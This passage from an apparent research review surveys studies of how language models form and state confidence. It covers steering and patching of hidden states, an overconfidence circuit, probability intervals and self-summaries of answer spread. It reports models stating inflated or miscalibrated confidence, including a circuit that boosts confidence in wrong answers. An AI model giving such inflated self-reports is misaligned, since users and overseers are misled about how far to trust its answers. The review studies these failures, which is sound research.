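Braun and colleagues tested whether the directions affect behaviour by adding them, one at a time, to Qwen3.5-27B's hidden states in a block of middle and later layers. They did this either while the model read the question or during a 50-token stretch of its reasoning. They report that the model hesitates and loses confidence, even on simple questions, and conclude that the directions influence behaviour rather than merely correlate with it.

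That conclusion is plausible for doubt in general, but the evidence is individual examples from one model with a fixed random seed. Braun and colleagues compare their directions with random ones when decoding words, but they don't describe doing this for steering, so steering with other directions might also cause the hesitation.

Examples can't establish that each category has its own effect either. A difference in the model's wording would be weak evidence, because the method builds each direction to raise the scores of certain words. If adding the ambiguity direction makes the model call a question ambiguous, that shows only that the lens works as intended. A change in the model's behavior would be more informative. If each category has its own effect, adding ambiguity should make the model ask what the person meant, adding incompleteness should make it look for the missing information,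 and adding conflicting evidence should make it compare sources.

To run this test, researchers could give the model a search tool and the option of asking a question, then count its choices when steered with each direction and with random vectors of the same size. They would use clear questions that the model answers correctly without steering, so that nothing in the text favored one response. If ambiguity and incompleteness led to different choices while the model's probabilities over the answers stayed about the same, the model would be using the kind of doubt as well as the amount. If both only made it hedge, the four directions would in practice all add the same doubt.

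## How does a model produce a stated confidence?

The easiest way to find out how sure a model is of an answer is to ask it. In most of the models that researchers have compared, the stated confidence barely correlates with the output probabilities. The two would rise and fall together if the stated confidence came straight from those probabilities.

### The gap between stated confidence and output probabilities

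*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and internal confidence in 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. On eight tasks with a fixed list of options, each model picked an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers also recorded the probability that the model gave to the option it picked. The correlation between the rating and the probability across individual questions averaged only 0.135. The correlation was higher, at 0.48, when both were averaged for each combination of task, model and prompt, but the question-level correlation is the relevant one for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

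The correlation is weak partly because many instruction-tuned models gave nearly every answer a probability close to 1 and a rating near the top of the scale, and two numbers that hardly vary can't correlate strongly. Zhang and colleagues call stated confidence a lossy channel because many different internal states can produce the same rating. When ratings were more spread out, they matched the probabilities' ranking of the answers better, but their values were further from the probabilities.

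Ratings also changed for reasons unrelated to the probabilities. When a prompt opened with criticism, approval or irrelevant text, models stated higher confidence and the correlation fell. Telling a model to reflect the probabilities of its final layer made no significant difference. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) covers five models and six levels of task, and reports a pooled correlation of only 0.086 between stated confidence and other signals, both behavioural and internal. Those other signals agreed moderately with each other in most cases.

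Models might express confidence better in words than in numbers. A model could use "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently, always at the same level of internal confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For every sentence a model wrote, they sampled more responses and took the share that didn't contradict it as the model's internal confidence in the sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all sentences containing a phrase to get the phrase's value for that model and dataset.

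These values carried over fairly well to new questions from the same dataset, with average errors of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On other datasets, the errors were 0.12 to 0.29. Different phrases also had similar values, so the choice between "likely" and "possibly" conveyed little. Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of that agreement came from sentences with no hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left those sentences out. A reader can therefore rely much more on whether such a model hedges than on which hedge it uses.

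Output probabilities also tend to be better calibrated than stated confidence. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a perfect score is 0. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) found that output probabilities were the best calibrated on multiple-choice questions, followed by consistency between samples, hedging phrases, and finally stated numbers. The difference can depend on the language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities on a test in African languages, but almost no difference in English.

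The studies conflict on whether instruction tuning makes stated confidence better calibrated. Zhang and colleagues measured a higher ECE in instruction-tuned models than in base models (0.287 against 0.191), while Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning consistently improved calibration. Their tasks, languages and prompts differ, which may be enough to explain the disagreement.

A rating could still depend on an internal state that doesn't match the output probabilities. Correlations between outputs can't confirm or rule this out, so they don't show that models make their ratings up.

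### Computed on request, or stored with the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for such a state, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. Their prompt showed the model a trivia question and its earlier answer, followed by a line break and a list of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ended with "Confidence:". The model then named a level without writing any reasoning. Its ratings were reasonably informative, with an AUROC of 0.71 for telling right answers from wrong ones and an ECE of 0.12.

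The model might compute its confidence only on request, from the question and answer, when it reaches the final colon. Or it might compute its confidence while processing the answer, store the result and retrieve it on request. The hidden state at the line break before the request can help distinguish these hypotheses. A language model processes text from left to right, so that state can't depend on anything later in the prompt. If it contains a confidence signal that controls the rating, the model computed that signal before the request.

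#### Steering, patching and noising

To steer Gemma's stated confidence, the researchers took 25 answers it had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 were correct, so the difference between the two groups' average hidden states couldn't simply reflect correctness. Adding this direction at the line break raised the stated confidence for other questions, and subtracting it lowered their stated confidence. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the final colon also worked, but best at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the token just before the answer, whose hidden state determines how the answer begins.

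The researchers used patching to test whether the hidden state at the line break is enough to produce a rating. They replaced the input vectors for the answer with averages from other questions, which lowered Gemma's stated confidence to the lowest level. They then restored one original hidden state at a time. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the colon recovered nearly all of it, but only in later layers. The colon result is less informative because the colon's final hidden state directly determines the rating.

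Noising instead tests whether the model needs the state. The researchers left the answer intact and replaced one hidden state with an average over 50 confident and 50 unconfident cases. This partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly around layer 25 for the line break and from about layer 30 for the colon. Replacing the state at the token after the line break again made no difference.

#### Swapping states between questions

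These results could still arise if the line break only stored the content of the answer, which later layers then judged. Kumaran and colleagues therefore moved the hidden state at the line break from one question to another. When the donor question had a low rating and the recipient a high one, the recipient's rating fell, and the reverse swap raised it. The recipient's own question and answer stayed in the prompt. Swaps between questions with similar ratings showed how much the swap itself disturbed the rating. The effect of swaps between mismatched ratings was well above that level and peaked at layer 26.

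So the model's state at the line break carries information about confidence that transfers across questions. That information might still be crude. The researchers matched donors and recipients on length, but a state that mainly marked a topic as obscure would also lower confidence wherever they inserted it.

#### Blocking the route from answer to rating

Attention blocking stops one token from receiving information directly from another. When Kumaran and colleagues blocked the final colon's attention to the question and answer, only about 10% of ratings changed, the same as when they blocked its attention to the unimportant token after the line break. If the model had computed its confidence on request, blocking attention to the question and answer should have changed far more ratings.

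With a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9, they could trace the route in more detail. Cutting the colon off from the line break changed about 21% of ratings, with the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. Cutting the line break off from the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22 to 28. The signal therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

The confidence signal also takes other routes. In the original prompt, cutting the colon off from the line break had no effect, probably because the more than a hundred tokens between them can pass the signal along. When no later token could read the answer, 70% of ratings changed, compared with 40% when only the line break could read it. Kumaran and colleagues describe storage and retrieval as the dominant mechanism but not the only one. "Substantial" may be safer than "dominant", since the line break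 alone restored a quarter of the lost confidence.

The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma with numerical ratings, maths problems and multiple-choice questions. It was less consistent in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering. Patching and swaps worked, but noising the line break had no effect, apparently because the written reasoning contains the same signal, especially near its end.

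Kumaran and colleagues also conclude that models compute confidence automatically as they answer, but this is harder to establish with their design. Gemma read its answer in a prompt where the first line introduced it as one Gemma had given before, and that line might itself trigger an assessment. The confidence instructions were also already at the top of the prompt when Gemma first wrote those answers. The experiments show that the assessment comes before the request for a rating, but they don't quite show that it happens whenever a model answers a question.

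### What the stored state adds to token probabilities

The stored signal might only summarize how probable the answer's tokens were. To check, Kumaran and colleagues computed six summaries of the token log-probabilities, including their mean, minimum and variance. Together these explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Adding the layer-40 hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. For comparison, Gemma's ratings in two runs with differently arranged prompts correlated at 0.63, so ratings from one run explained about 40% of the variation in the other.

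The researchers take this as evidence that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, which this report calls a self-evaluation signal. The null result at the token just before the answer supports this interpretation, because the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token there. A probe could read some information about the later rating at that token, but changing the hidden state did not affect the rating.

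However, the six summaries describe only the answer the model gave, not how it spread the rest of its probability over answers with other meanings. Kossen and colleagues could predict that spread from hidden states at the end of an answer, so some of the extra 38% may be ordinary first-order uncertainty that token log-probabilities measure badly. Adding semantic entropy to the six summaries would show how much.

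### Correctness and readiness to commit

A follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), tested what stated confidence best predicts. Models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a later prompt, they saw each answer again and chose either to show it to an imaginary user (commit) or to say "I don't know" (abstain). The request for a rating did not mention this choice. Kumaran then measured how well each kind of confidence predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model committed to it.

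The first tests used Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B without reasoning, each on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Measure | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for the decision minus AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 0.62–0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 |
| Stated confidence, in words | 0.53–0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Stated confidence, as a number | 0.51–0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 |

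Output probabilities predicted the decision and correctness about equally well, with the difference close to zero or negative in seven of eight cases. Stated confidence predicted the decision much better than it predicted correctness. The same was true in 15 of 16 tests with reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.

A difference like this can arise even if stated confidence is just an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its estimate falls below some threshold, the estimate will predict abstention very well, but it will predict correctness well only if it is accurate. Kumaran tried to rule this out by removing the part of stated confidence that output probabilities could account for. In the models that didn't reason, what remained still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated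 confidence contains a separate component, a readiness to commit to the answer.

The test doesn't fully exclude the simpler explanation. A model might judge correctness badly, for example because familiar names make it too confident, and use the same bad judgement for both the rating and the decision whether to abstain. The errors in that judgement would then predict abstention without predicting correctness, which is what Kumaran found. Under either explanation, a rating is better evidence of whether the model will abstain than of whether its answer is right.

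Hidden states gave a similar result. Kumaran trained two probes on Gemma 4 31B at the position just after the answer, before the model had seen the prompt about abstaining. One predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94, and the other predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.66. Their directions were almost exactly perpendicular. At the end of the question, the scores were only 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the decision signal appears once there is an answer to assess.

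To test for a causal effect, Kumaran took the direction for stated confidence and removed the part it shared with the direction for output probabilities. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. Kumaran claims that the confidence rating and the decision to abstain draw on the same internal state, not that the rating causes the decision. Steering along the separate direction for output probabilities also changed how often the model abstained, so those probabilities matter too.

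Other experiments also indicate that abstention depends on more than one signal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence and output probabilities each helped predict abstention in four models, even after controlling for the other. But the balance between these signals may vary with the task. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), a model chose between two options based on stimuli of varying strength. Its abstentions overlapped by 91.6% with those of a simple rule that abstains when the scores for the two options are closest.

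### A circuit that inflates confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied why stated confidence is so often too high. They had two small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they made a second prompt with the correct answer in its place. They kept the cases where the model was less confident in the correct answer, because something other than the truth must have supported its confidence in the wrong one.

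They then estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the gap between its scores for high ratings (70 and above) and low ones (30 and below). Both models have more than half a million connections, but removing the 3,000 most important ones shrank the gap by 74% to 79%. The most important components were in the middle and later layers, and they were largely the same across three question sets.

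#### Replacing the answer

A control experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct tested whether this circuit responds to the truth of an answer. The researchers replaced the model's wrong answers in four different ways. The examples in the table come from a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, which the model had answered with "architect".

| Replacement | Example | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
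| Correct answer | "politician" | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | "political leader" | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | "priest" | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | "board game" | −8.68 |

Every replacement lowered the model's confidence by about the same amount, and all four led back to largely the same components. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit makes the model confident in what it said, whether or not it is true. In a related finding, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) reports that presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it reduced overconfidence and improved calibration by up to 26%.

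These models also contain components that raise stated confidence in response to correct answers, at least some of the time. Zhao and colleagues' first analysis covered only cases where the correct answer lowered confidence. When they repeated it on cases where the correct answer raised confidence, they found a different circuit, which shared none of its ten most important components with the first.

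#### Correcting the ratings

Steering the ten most important components against inflation improved calibration. On PopQA, ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. This supports the claim that the circuit causes overconfidence. It doesn't show that the corrected ratings separate right answers from wrong ones any better, because a model that stated its average accuracy every time would have an ECE of 0.

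For Llama, the steering strength with the lowest ECE had a Brier score of 0.161. Slightly weaker steering had a higher ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score of 0.146. The stronger steering probably removed some useful differences between ratings along with the inflation.

The circuit also overlaps little with the one that recalls the answer, although Teplica and colleagues found that recall and decoded uncertainty rely on many of the same mechanisms. If both findings hold, the model may make poor use of any signal from a failed recall when it rates its confidence.

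### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B contain better information about accuracy than the models' confidence ratings do. They had each model answer every question 50 times and trained a linear probe to predict the share of right answers. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only how likely it was to answer correctly.

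In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the two probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions. But their directions were almost perpendicular, with a similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Steering along a direction for stated confidence changed the ratings, moving Mistral's average on maths questions from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%.

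Perpendicular probes are weak evidence for separate representations, as with Cohen and colleagues' probes for different question sets. Miao and Ungar also trained their two probes on hidden states from different prompts. When they used the difference between the averages of high and low groups to find each direction, the two directions were modestly related, with a similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence.

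The link reversed when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. The similarity between the two directions fell as low as −0.63, so hidden states that pointed towards high stated confidence tended to point away from accuracy. Steering the rating in this setting also made the answers less accurate. Miao and Ungar attribute this to the reasoning, which they say disturbs the confidence signal. Whatever the cause, the relationship between the two directions isn't a fixed property of a model.

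They correct this by reading the expected accuracy with the first probe and steering the rating to match it, in a separate run that doesn't change the answer. This improved calibration four- to sevenfold, so these models' ratings had left out information about accuracy that a simple probe could find. Unlike Gemma, these models rate their confidence without answering, so they have no answer to evaluate and must predict their performance from the question.

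### How a real signal can give a misleading report

Evidence that a stored state controls the rating is compatible with evidence that ratings are inflated and don't match accuracy. An internal state can cause a report and still predict correctness poorly, and later steps can distort the report further.

Suppose a stored state ranks right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70, and later layers add 20 points to every rating. The ranking stays the same, so AUROC is still 0.70, but calibration gets much worse. Subtracting the 20 points restores the calibration but doesn't improve the ranking, which can't be better than the stored state allows. If the model then rounds most ratings to 90 or 95, many differences in the stored state disappear from the report, and the stated confidence correlates less with any internal measure.

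Each part of this account has some support. Kumaran found that the state after the answer follows the later decision much more closely than it does correctness. The inflation circuit acts at the last token of the prompt, which corresponds to the colon where Gemma retrieves its stored signal, so it could well push ratings up after retrieval. This is still a conjecture because the circuit comes from models about a ninth of Gemma's size. Researchers could test it by steering the line break in one model with the circuit switched on and off. If the circuit only adds inflation, steering should move the ratings about equally in both conditions.

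Gemma's ratings count as grounded reports in at least one sense, because changing an internal state while keeping the question and answer the same changes the rating in the expected direction. But Gemma is prompted to rate how likely the answer is to be correct, and the state behind the rating may be closer to a tendency to stand by that answer.

### One rating for two kinds of doubt

Even an accurate self-evaluation signal is not the same as doubt about a probability. A rating of 50% is right for a call of "heads" with either of the two coins and for a blind guess at "kichwa", so the rating can't show whether the probability came from good evidence or from ignorance.

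In Gemma 4, the probe for the later decision outperformed a combination of both stated ratings and the output probabilities by about 0.12 AUROC, so the model's state after an answer contains information that these scores don't capture. But almost all the questions in these experiments have one accepted answer, so they can't show whether the extra information distinguishes missing knowledge from a question without a single accepted answer.

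Kumaran and colleagues' swap could be used for that test. Researchers could collect answers that a model rates at 50%, some to open questions such as coin tosses and others to factual questions where it is guessing. They could then swap the hidden states at the line break between the two groups. The rating should stay at 50% after the swap. If a model with a search tool now tried to look up the result of a coin toss, or gave odds for "kichwa" instead of looking it up, the stored state would contain the reason for the model's doubt as well as the amount.

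## Can a model state how unsure it is of its own probabilities?

A probability interval could show how unsure a model is of its estimate, which a single rating can't. A model could answer "exactly 50%" for a fair coin toss and "anywhere from 0 to 100%" for "kichwa". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) points out that people already use ranges such as "60% to 70%" to signal that an estimate is rough, while an exact number from a machine can suggest more precision than the estimate has.

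Yang and colleagues prompted language models directly for such intervals. They wanted separate scores for the uncertainty that comes from the question, which they call first-order, and for the model's uncertainty about its own probabilities.

### Prices, intervals and possibility scores

To measure first-order uncertainty, the method prompts the model to price bets on possible answers. Each bet pays $1 if its answer is correct and nothing otherwise, and the model gives the most it would pay for it. This follows the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who treated probabilities as betting prices. Prices that break the rules of probability guarantee a loss. For example, someone who pays 60 cents for a bet on heads and 60 cents for one on tails spends $1.20 to win $1. The prices must therefore add up to exactly $1, and a program repeats the prompt until they do. The first-order score is the entropy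 of the prices.

The simplest way to elicit second-order uncertainty is to prompt the model for the lowest and highest plausible probability of each answer. If the answers are mutually exclusive, their lowest probabilities should add up to no more than 1.

Another method collects exact probabilities from different models, or from runs of one model with different random seeds, and uses the lowest and highest as the ends of the interval. No single output includes an estimate of its own uncertainty, so the interval measures disagreement among the outputs, as an ensemble does.

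The last method asks for a possibility score from 0 to 1 for each answer and for "none of the above", and the scores don't have to add up to 1. Yang and colleagues divide every score by the largest, then use the second-largest result as the measure of imprecision. If the answers score 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, the imprecision is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. This method can fail to distinguish the two coins. Heads and tails are both entirely possible for a fair coin, so a model that gave each a score of 1 would get the maximum imprecision, just as it would for the magician's coin.

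### From several intervals to one score

For a single answer, imprecision is just the width of its interval. To score a whole question, Yang and colleagues use maximum mean imprecision, a measure from *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025). It considers every possible set A of answers and finds the largest gap between the upper probability u(A) and the lower probability l(A) that the right answer is in the set:

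imprecision = max over A of [u(A) − l(A)] ≤ 1 − Σ l(y).

The number of sets doubles with each extra answer, so in practice they use the upper bound on the right, which needs only the lower probability l(y) of each answer y. The bound holds because l(A) is at least the sum of the lower probabilities of the answers in A, and u(A) is at most 1 minus the sum for the answers outside A. The difference u(A) − l(A) is therefore at most 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities of all the answers.

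Suppose a model gives these intervals for the year a bridge opened, and one of the three years is right.

| Answer | Lower probability | Upper probability | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1931 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1923 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The lower probabilities add up to 0.6, so the limit is 0.4. The exact value is 0.3, the largest width in the table. Including pairs of years doesn't change this value, because each pair has the same width as the year it leaves out. For example, "1932 or 1931" is right exactly when 1923 is wrong, so its probability is between 0.7 and 0.9, a width of 0.2, the same as for 1923.

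With more answers, sets can matter a great deal. If ten answers each have an interval from 0.05 to 0.15, each interval is only 0.1 wide, but the probability that one of the first five is right could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, a gap of 0.5, which is the limit in this case.

The limit correctly separates the coin, whose lower probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0, from "kichwa", whose lower probabilities of 0 and 0 give 1. But it doesn't depend on the upper probabilities, so raising the upper probability of 1932 from 0.6 to 0.7 would increase the exact imprecision to 0.4 without changing the limit.

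### The letter-shifting task

Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 mini infer a rule from examples in its prompt so that they could vary the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The rule moved each letter 13 places through the alphabet and then moved the last letter to the front, so APPLE became NCCYR and then RNCCY. They also made each output letter lower-case with probability p, but ignored case when marking answers.

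The random lower-casing counts as first-order uncertainty because it leaves several acceptable outputs however well the model knows the rule. The number of examples controls how much the model can learn about the rule, and therefore how much second-order uncertainty it has.

With 80 examples in the prompt, raising p from 0 to 0.5 increased the betting score roughly in proportion and lowered plain stated confidence. The width of the intervals and the disagreement between runs hardly changed. Possibility scores were more sensitive to the noise, as expected from the coin example.

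The researchers then fixed p at 0.25 and varied the number of examples. As the model saw more examples, its intervals narrowed closely in line with its prediction error, but its plain stated confidence didn't improve in the same way.

The low rating was reasonable if the model took "correct" to mean the exact string. At p = 0.25, a four-letter output has only a 32% chance of being all capitals, even if the model knows the rule perfectly. On that reading, the model looks underconfident only because the marking ignored case.

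#### Could the model be counting examples?

The betting score and the interval width responded to different changes, so the model wasn't restating one level of doubt in two formats. But this is a difference in behaviour, and both changes were visible in the prompt. Mixed capitals could have led the model to spread its bets, and a long list of examples could have led it to narrow its intervals. Many statistics texts explain that more data gives narrower intervals, and a model could apply that lesson without any information about how well it had learned this particular rule.

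The experiment also leaves out one comparison needed for a full separation. When Yang and colleagues varied the number of examples, they compared the intervals with plain stated confidence but not with the betting score. The betting score should stay about the same as examples accumulate, apart from any change in the model's estimate of the noise.

Counting examples is often a sensible way to judge evidence, but it fails when the examples don't help. Researchers could test for this by filling the prompt with 80 copies of one example, or by keeping 80 different examples and replacing the well-known 13-place shift cipher with a less common one. If the intervals followed the model's errors and not the length of the list, counting couldn't explain them, though the model might still be judging the rule's difficulty from the text.

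Nobody examined GPT-5 mini's internal states in this experiment, and outside researchers can't. With an open-weight model, they could steer or patch hidden states while keeping the prompt fixed. The most useful result would be if the model's stated interval widened around the same midpoint. If the midpoint moved instead, the intervention might only have changed the kind of confidence signal researchers have already traced in Gemma.

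### Questions with one answer and with several

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 questions from each of three datasets. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with one right answer per question, while AmbigQA and MAQA include questions with several right answers.

#### Detecting ambiguity

The betting score was the best at detecting questions with several correct answers, for both models and both datasets. It beat semantic entropy, the clarification method of Hou and colleagues, and a prompt that asked how likely the question was to be ambiguous. On MAQA, it also ranked questions by the spread of their reference answers better than predictive entropy did, scoring 0.73 against 0.66, where guessing would score 0.5.

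Some of this success may come from a step before the betting. For open-ended questions, the model first lists every answer that would be correct under some reasonable reading. A question with five listed answers will tend to have higher entropy than one with a single answer, even if the prices have little effect on the model's bets. Using the length of the list alone as a score would show how much the bets add.

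#### Detecting errors

The next test used only questions with one right answer. It measured, by AUROC, how well each score predicted whether the model's answer was wrong. "Four guesses" means asking the model for its four most likely answers with a confidence for each, then using only the confidence in the top one.

| Method | GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | GPT-5, MAQA | GPT-5, AmbigQA | Gemini, MMLU-Pro | Gemini, MAQA | Gemini, AmbigQA |
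|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stated confidence | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Four guesses | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Probability intervals | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Spread over several runs | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Possibility scores | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Asking GPT-5 for intervals was no better than asking it for a single number. For Gemini, intervals were better by 0.04 to 0.05, although asking for four guesses gave part of that improvement on MMLU-Pro. Intervals had the best average rank across the six tests because they never did badly. In contrast, the spread over several runs was the best of these methods for GPT-5 and the worst for Gemini on AmbigQA.

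This test can't show that the intervals measure second-order uncertainty in particular, because a low probability for the chosen answer also predicts errors on questions with one right answer.

Ambiguous questions are more informative. Yang and colleagues report that, on these questions, interval width tracked the distance between a model's answers and Tomov and colleagues' Wikipedia frequencies more closely than stated confidence did. All three of their second-order scores also ranked questions by that distance consistently well. This is probably their best evidence from real questions that the intervals contain information beyond ordinary confidence, although a model that always answers "Elsa" out of habit can be far from the frequencies without lacking knowledge.

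The product of the betting score and a second-order score predicted mismatches with the reference answer better than any baseline when both ambiguity and missing knowledge could cause a mismatch. This gain is consistent with the two scores containing different information, but it doesn't show where either score comes from.

#### Choosing the highest lower probability

If a model's probability intervals describe its beliefs, its choices should be consistent with them. Suppose it gives England a probability of 0.4 to 0.5 and Wales 0.2 to 0.7. The midpoints are equal, so exact probabilities might not favour either. A cautious rule that compares the lower bounds favours England, while an optimistic rule that compares the upper bounds favours Wales.

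On AmbigQA, the models' answers matched the cautious rule more often than they matched the optimistic rule, the highest exact probability, or a choice based on averaging over clarifications. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models choose rationally under imprecise probabilities.

The match could also arise because the model's choice influences the interval it states. In their setup, the model picks an answer and then reflects on it, so it could justify the choice by giving that answer's probability a high lower bound. This could happen even if the model were miscalibrated or had no interval in mind when it chose. To separate the explanations, one could elicit the intervals in a conversation where the model never sees its choice, and look only at questions where the rules disagree.

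### Are the stated ranges wide enough?

Checking whether a probability interval has the right width is hard because most questions have no known true probability. Population statistics are an exception. The share of adults with a disease is also the chance that a randomly chosen adult has it, so a model's range for that share expresses uncertainty about a probability whose true value is known.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which eleven models estimated health, personality and labour market statistics and gave a 95% interval for each. Depending on the model, the intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models made more accurate estimates, but more reasoning did not consistently help.

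Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found the same problem with rough estimates of quantities. Across several models, 99% confidence intervals contained the right answer 65% of the time. Epstein and colleagues suggest that models behave as if they sample only from the middle of their distribution.

In both studies, the researchers could correct the coverage with conformal prediction, which adjusts intervals using questions with known answers. The adjusted intervals are more useful, but their extra width comes from the observed errors, not from the model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

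These results are consistent with those of Yang and colleagues. A model can do well on their error-detection and ranking tests by giving wider intervals when it knows less, even if every interval is far too narrow. A user who takes the stated limits literally could still be badly misled.

For another comparison, researchers can compute probability intervals from variants of an open-weight model. Manchingal and colleagues take the lowest and highest probabilities that several adapters give each answer. Their system commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability exceeds the highest probability of every alternative. With Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the system committed on 73% to 91% of multiple-choice questions and was right on 89% to 98% of those. It committed less often when the supplied context was corrupted.

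The models don't state these intervals, but the adapters' disagreement depends on the weights, so it could be used to check stated intervals without relying on the model's wording. If a model gave wider ranges on questions where its own adapters disagreed more, even among questions that seemed similarly difficult, counting examples in the prompt would be a poor explanation for the widths.

### Can a model describe the spread of its own answers?

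A model that can't report its first-order uncertainty accurately is unlikely to report doubt about that uncertainty well. In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe the answers they would give if sampled many times. An ideal summary would include the same options in the same proportions as the samples, such as "probably Paris, but it could be Marseille."

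The researchers checked each summary against 50 sampled answers from the same model. A separate judge model predicted a missing word in another answer, once given the summary and once given the 50 samples. If the summary contains the same information as the samples, the two predictions should match. The score is the average distance between them, so lower is better. In 93% of comparisons between summaries of known quality, a good summary scored better than one that left out some possibilities or details.

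The baseline was the model's most likely answer, with no mention of alternatives. The table shows results for four of the models, in thousandths, averaged over three sets of factual questions.

| Model | Most likely answer only | Summary on request | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 |
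| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 |

Asking for a summary generally worked no better than asking for one answer, and in some cases worked worse. A few of the smaller models improved by one or two points. Four models trained to reason did no better. The models could summarise well enough when the researchers sampled ten answers and put them in the prompt. With samples from Qwen2.5 72B, the model's summaries were about as good as summaries written by people.

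The failure was therefore in finding the options, not in describing them. Qwen2.5 72B's summaries after reasoning listed several options 85% of the time when its samples differed in meaning, and 67% of the time when the samples all had the same meaning. The researchers call the variety in the summaries and the variety in the samples nearly independent, though these figures show a weak connection. The summaries contained the right answer slightly more often than the single answers did (74% against 71%), so the extra options were often plausible, even though the model would not have given them as answers.

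The prompts probably encouraged this by asking for all the possibilities, which can lead a model to list several even when it would always give the same answer. But the result also matters for Yang and colleagues' method, because on open-ended questions their intervals apply to candidates that a model listed on request, and some of those may be answers it would rarely or never give.

Fine-tuning didn't solve the problem either. After training on 10,000 summaries of real samples, Qwen3 8B scored better on the training questions but not on new ones. Kossen and colleagues, however, could predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of Llama-3-70B and several smaller models. A model may therefore encode how much its answers would vary and still fail to describe that variation, though the comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used mostly different models.

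### Rating one's own ratings

Reinforcement learning has been more successful at making stated confidence match output variance. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to give a confidence rating for every sentence they wrote. The researchers compared each rating with the sentence's consistency across sampled responses, which they treated as the model's internal confidence.

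Their method adds a second report, in which the model predicts how well its ratings match that consistency. If a response has ten sentences and five have a rating close enough to the sampled consistency, the actual match is 0.5. The accuracy of the model's prediction is then

Z = 1 − (predicted match − actual match)².

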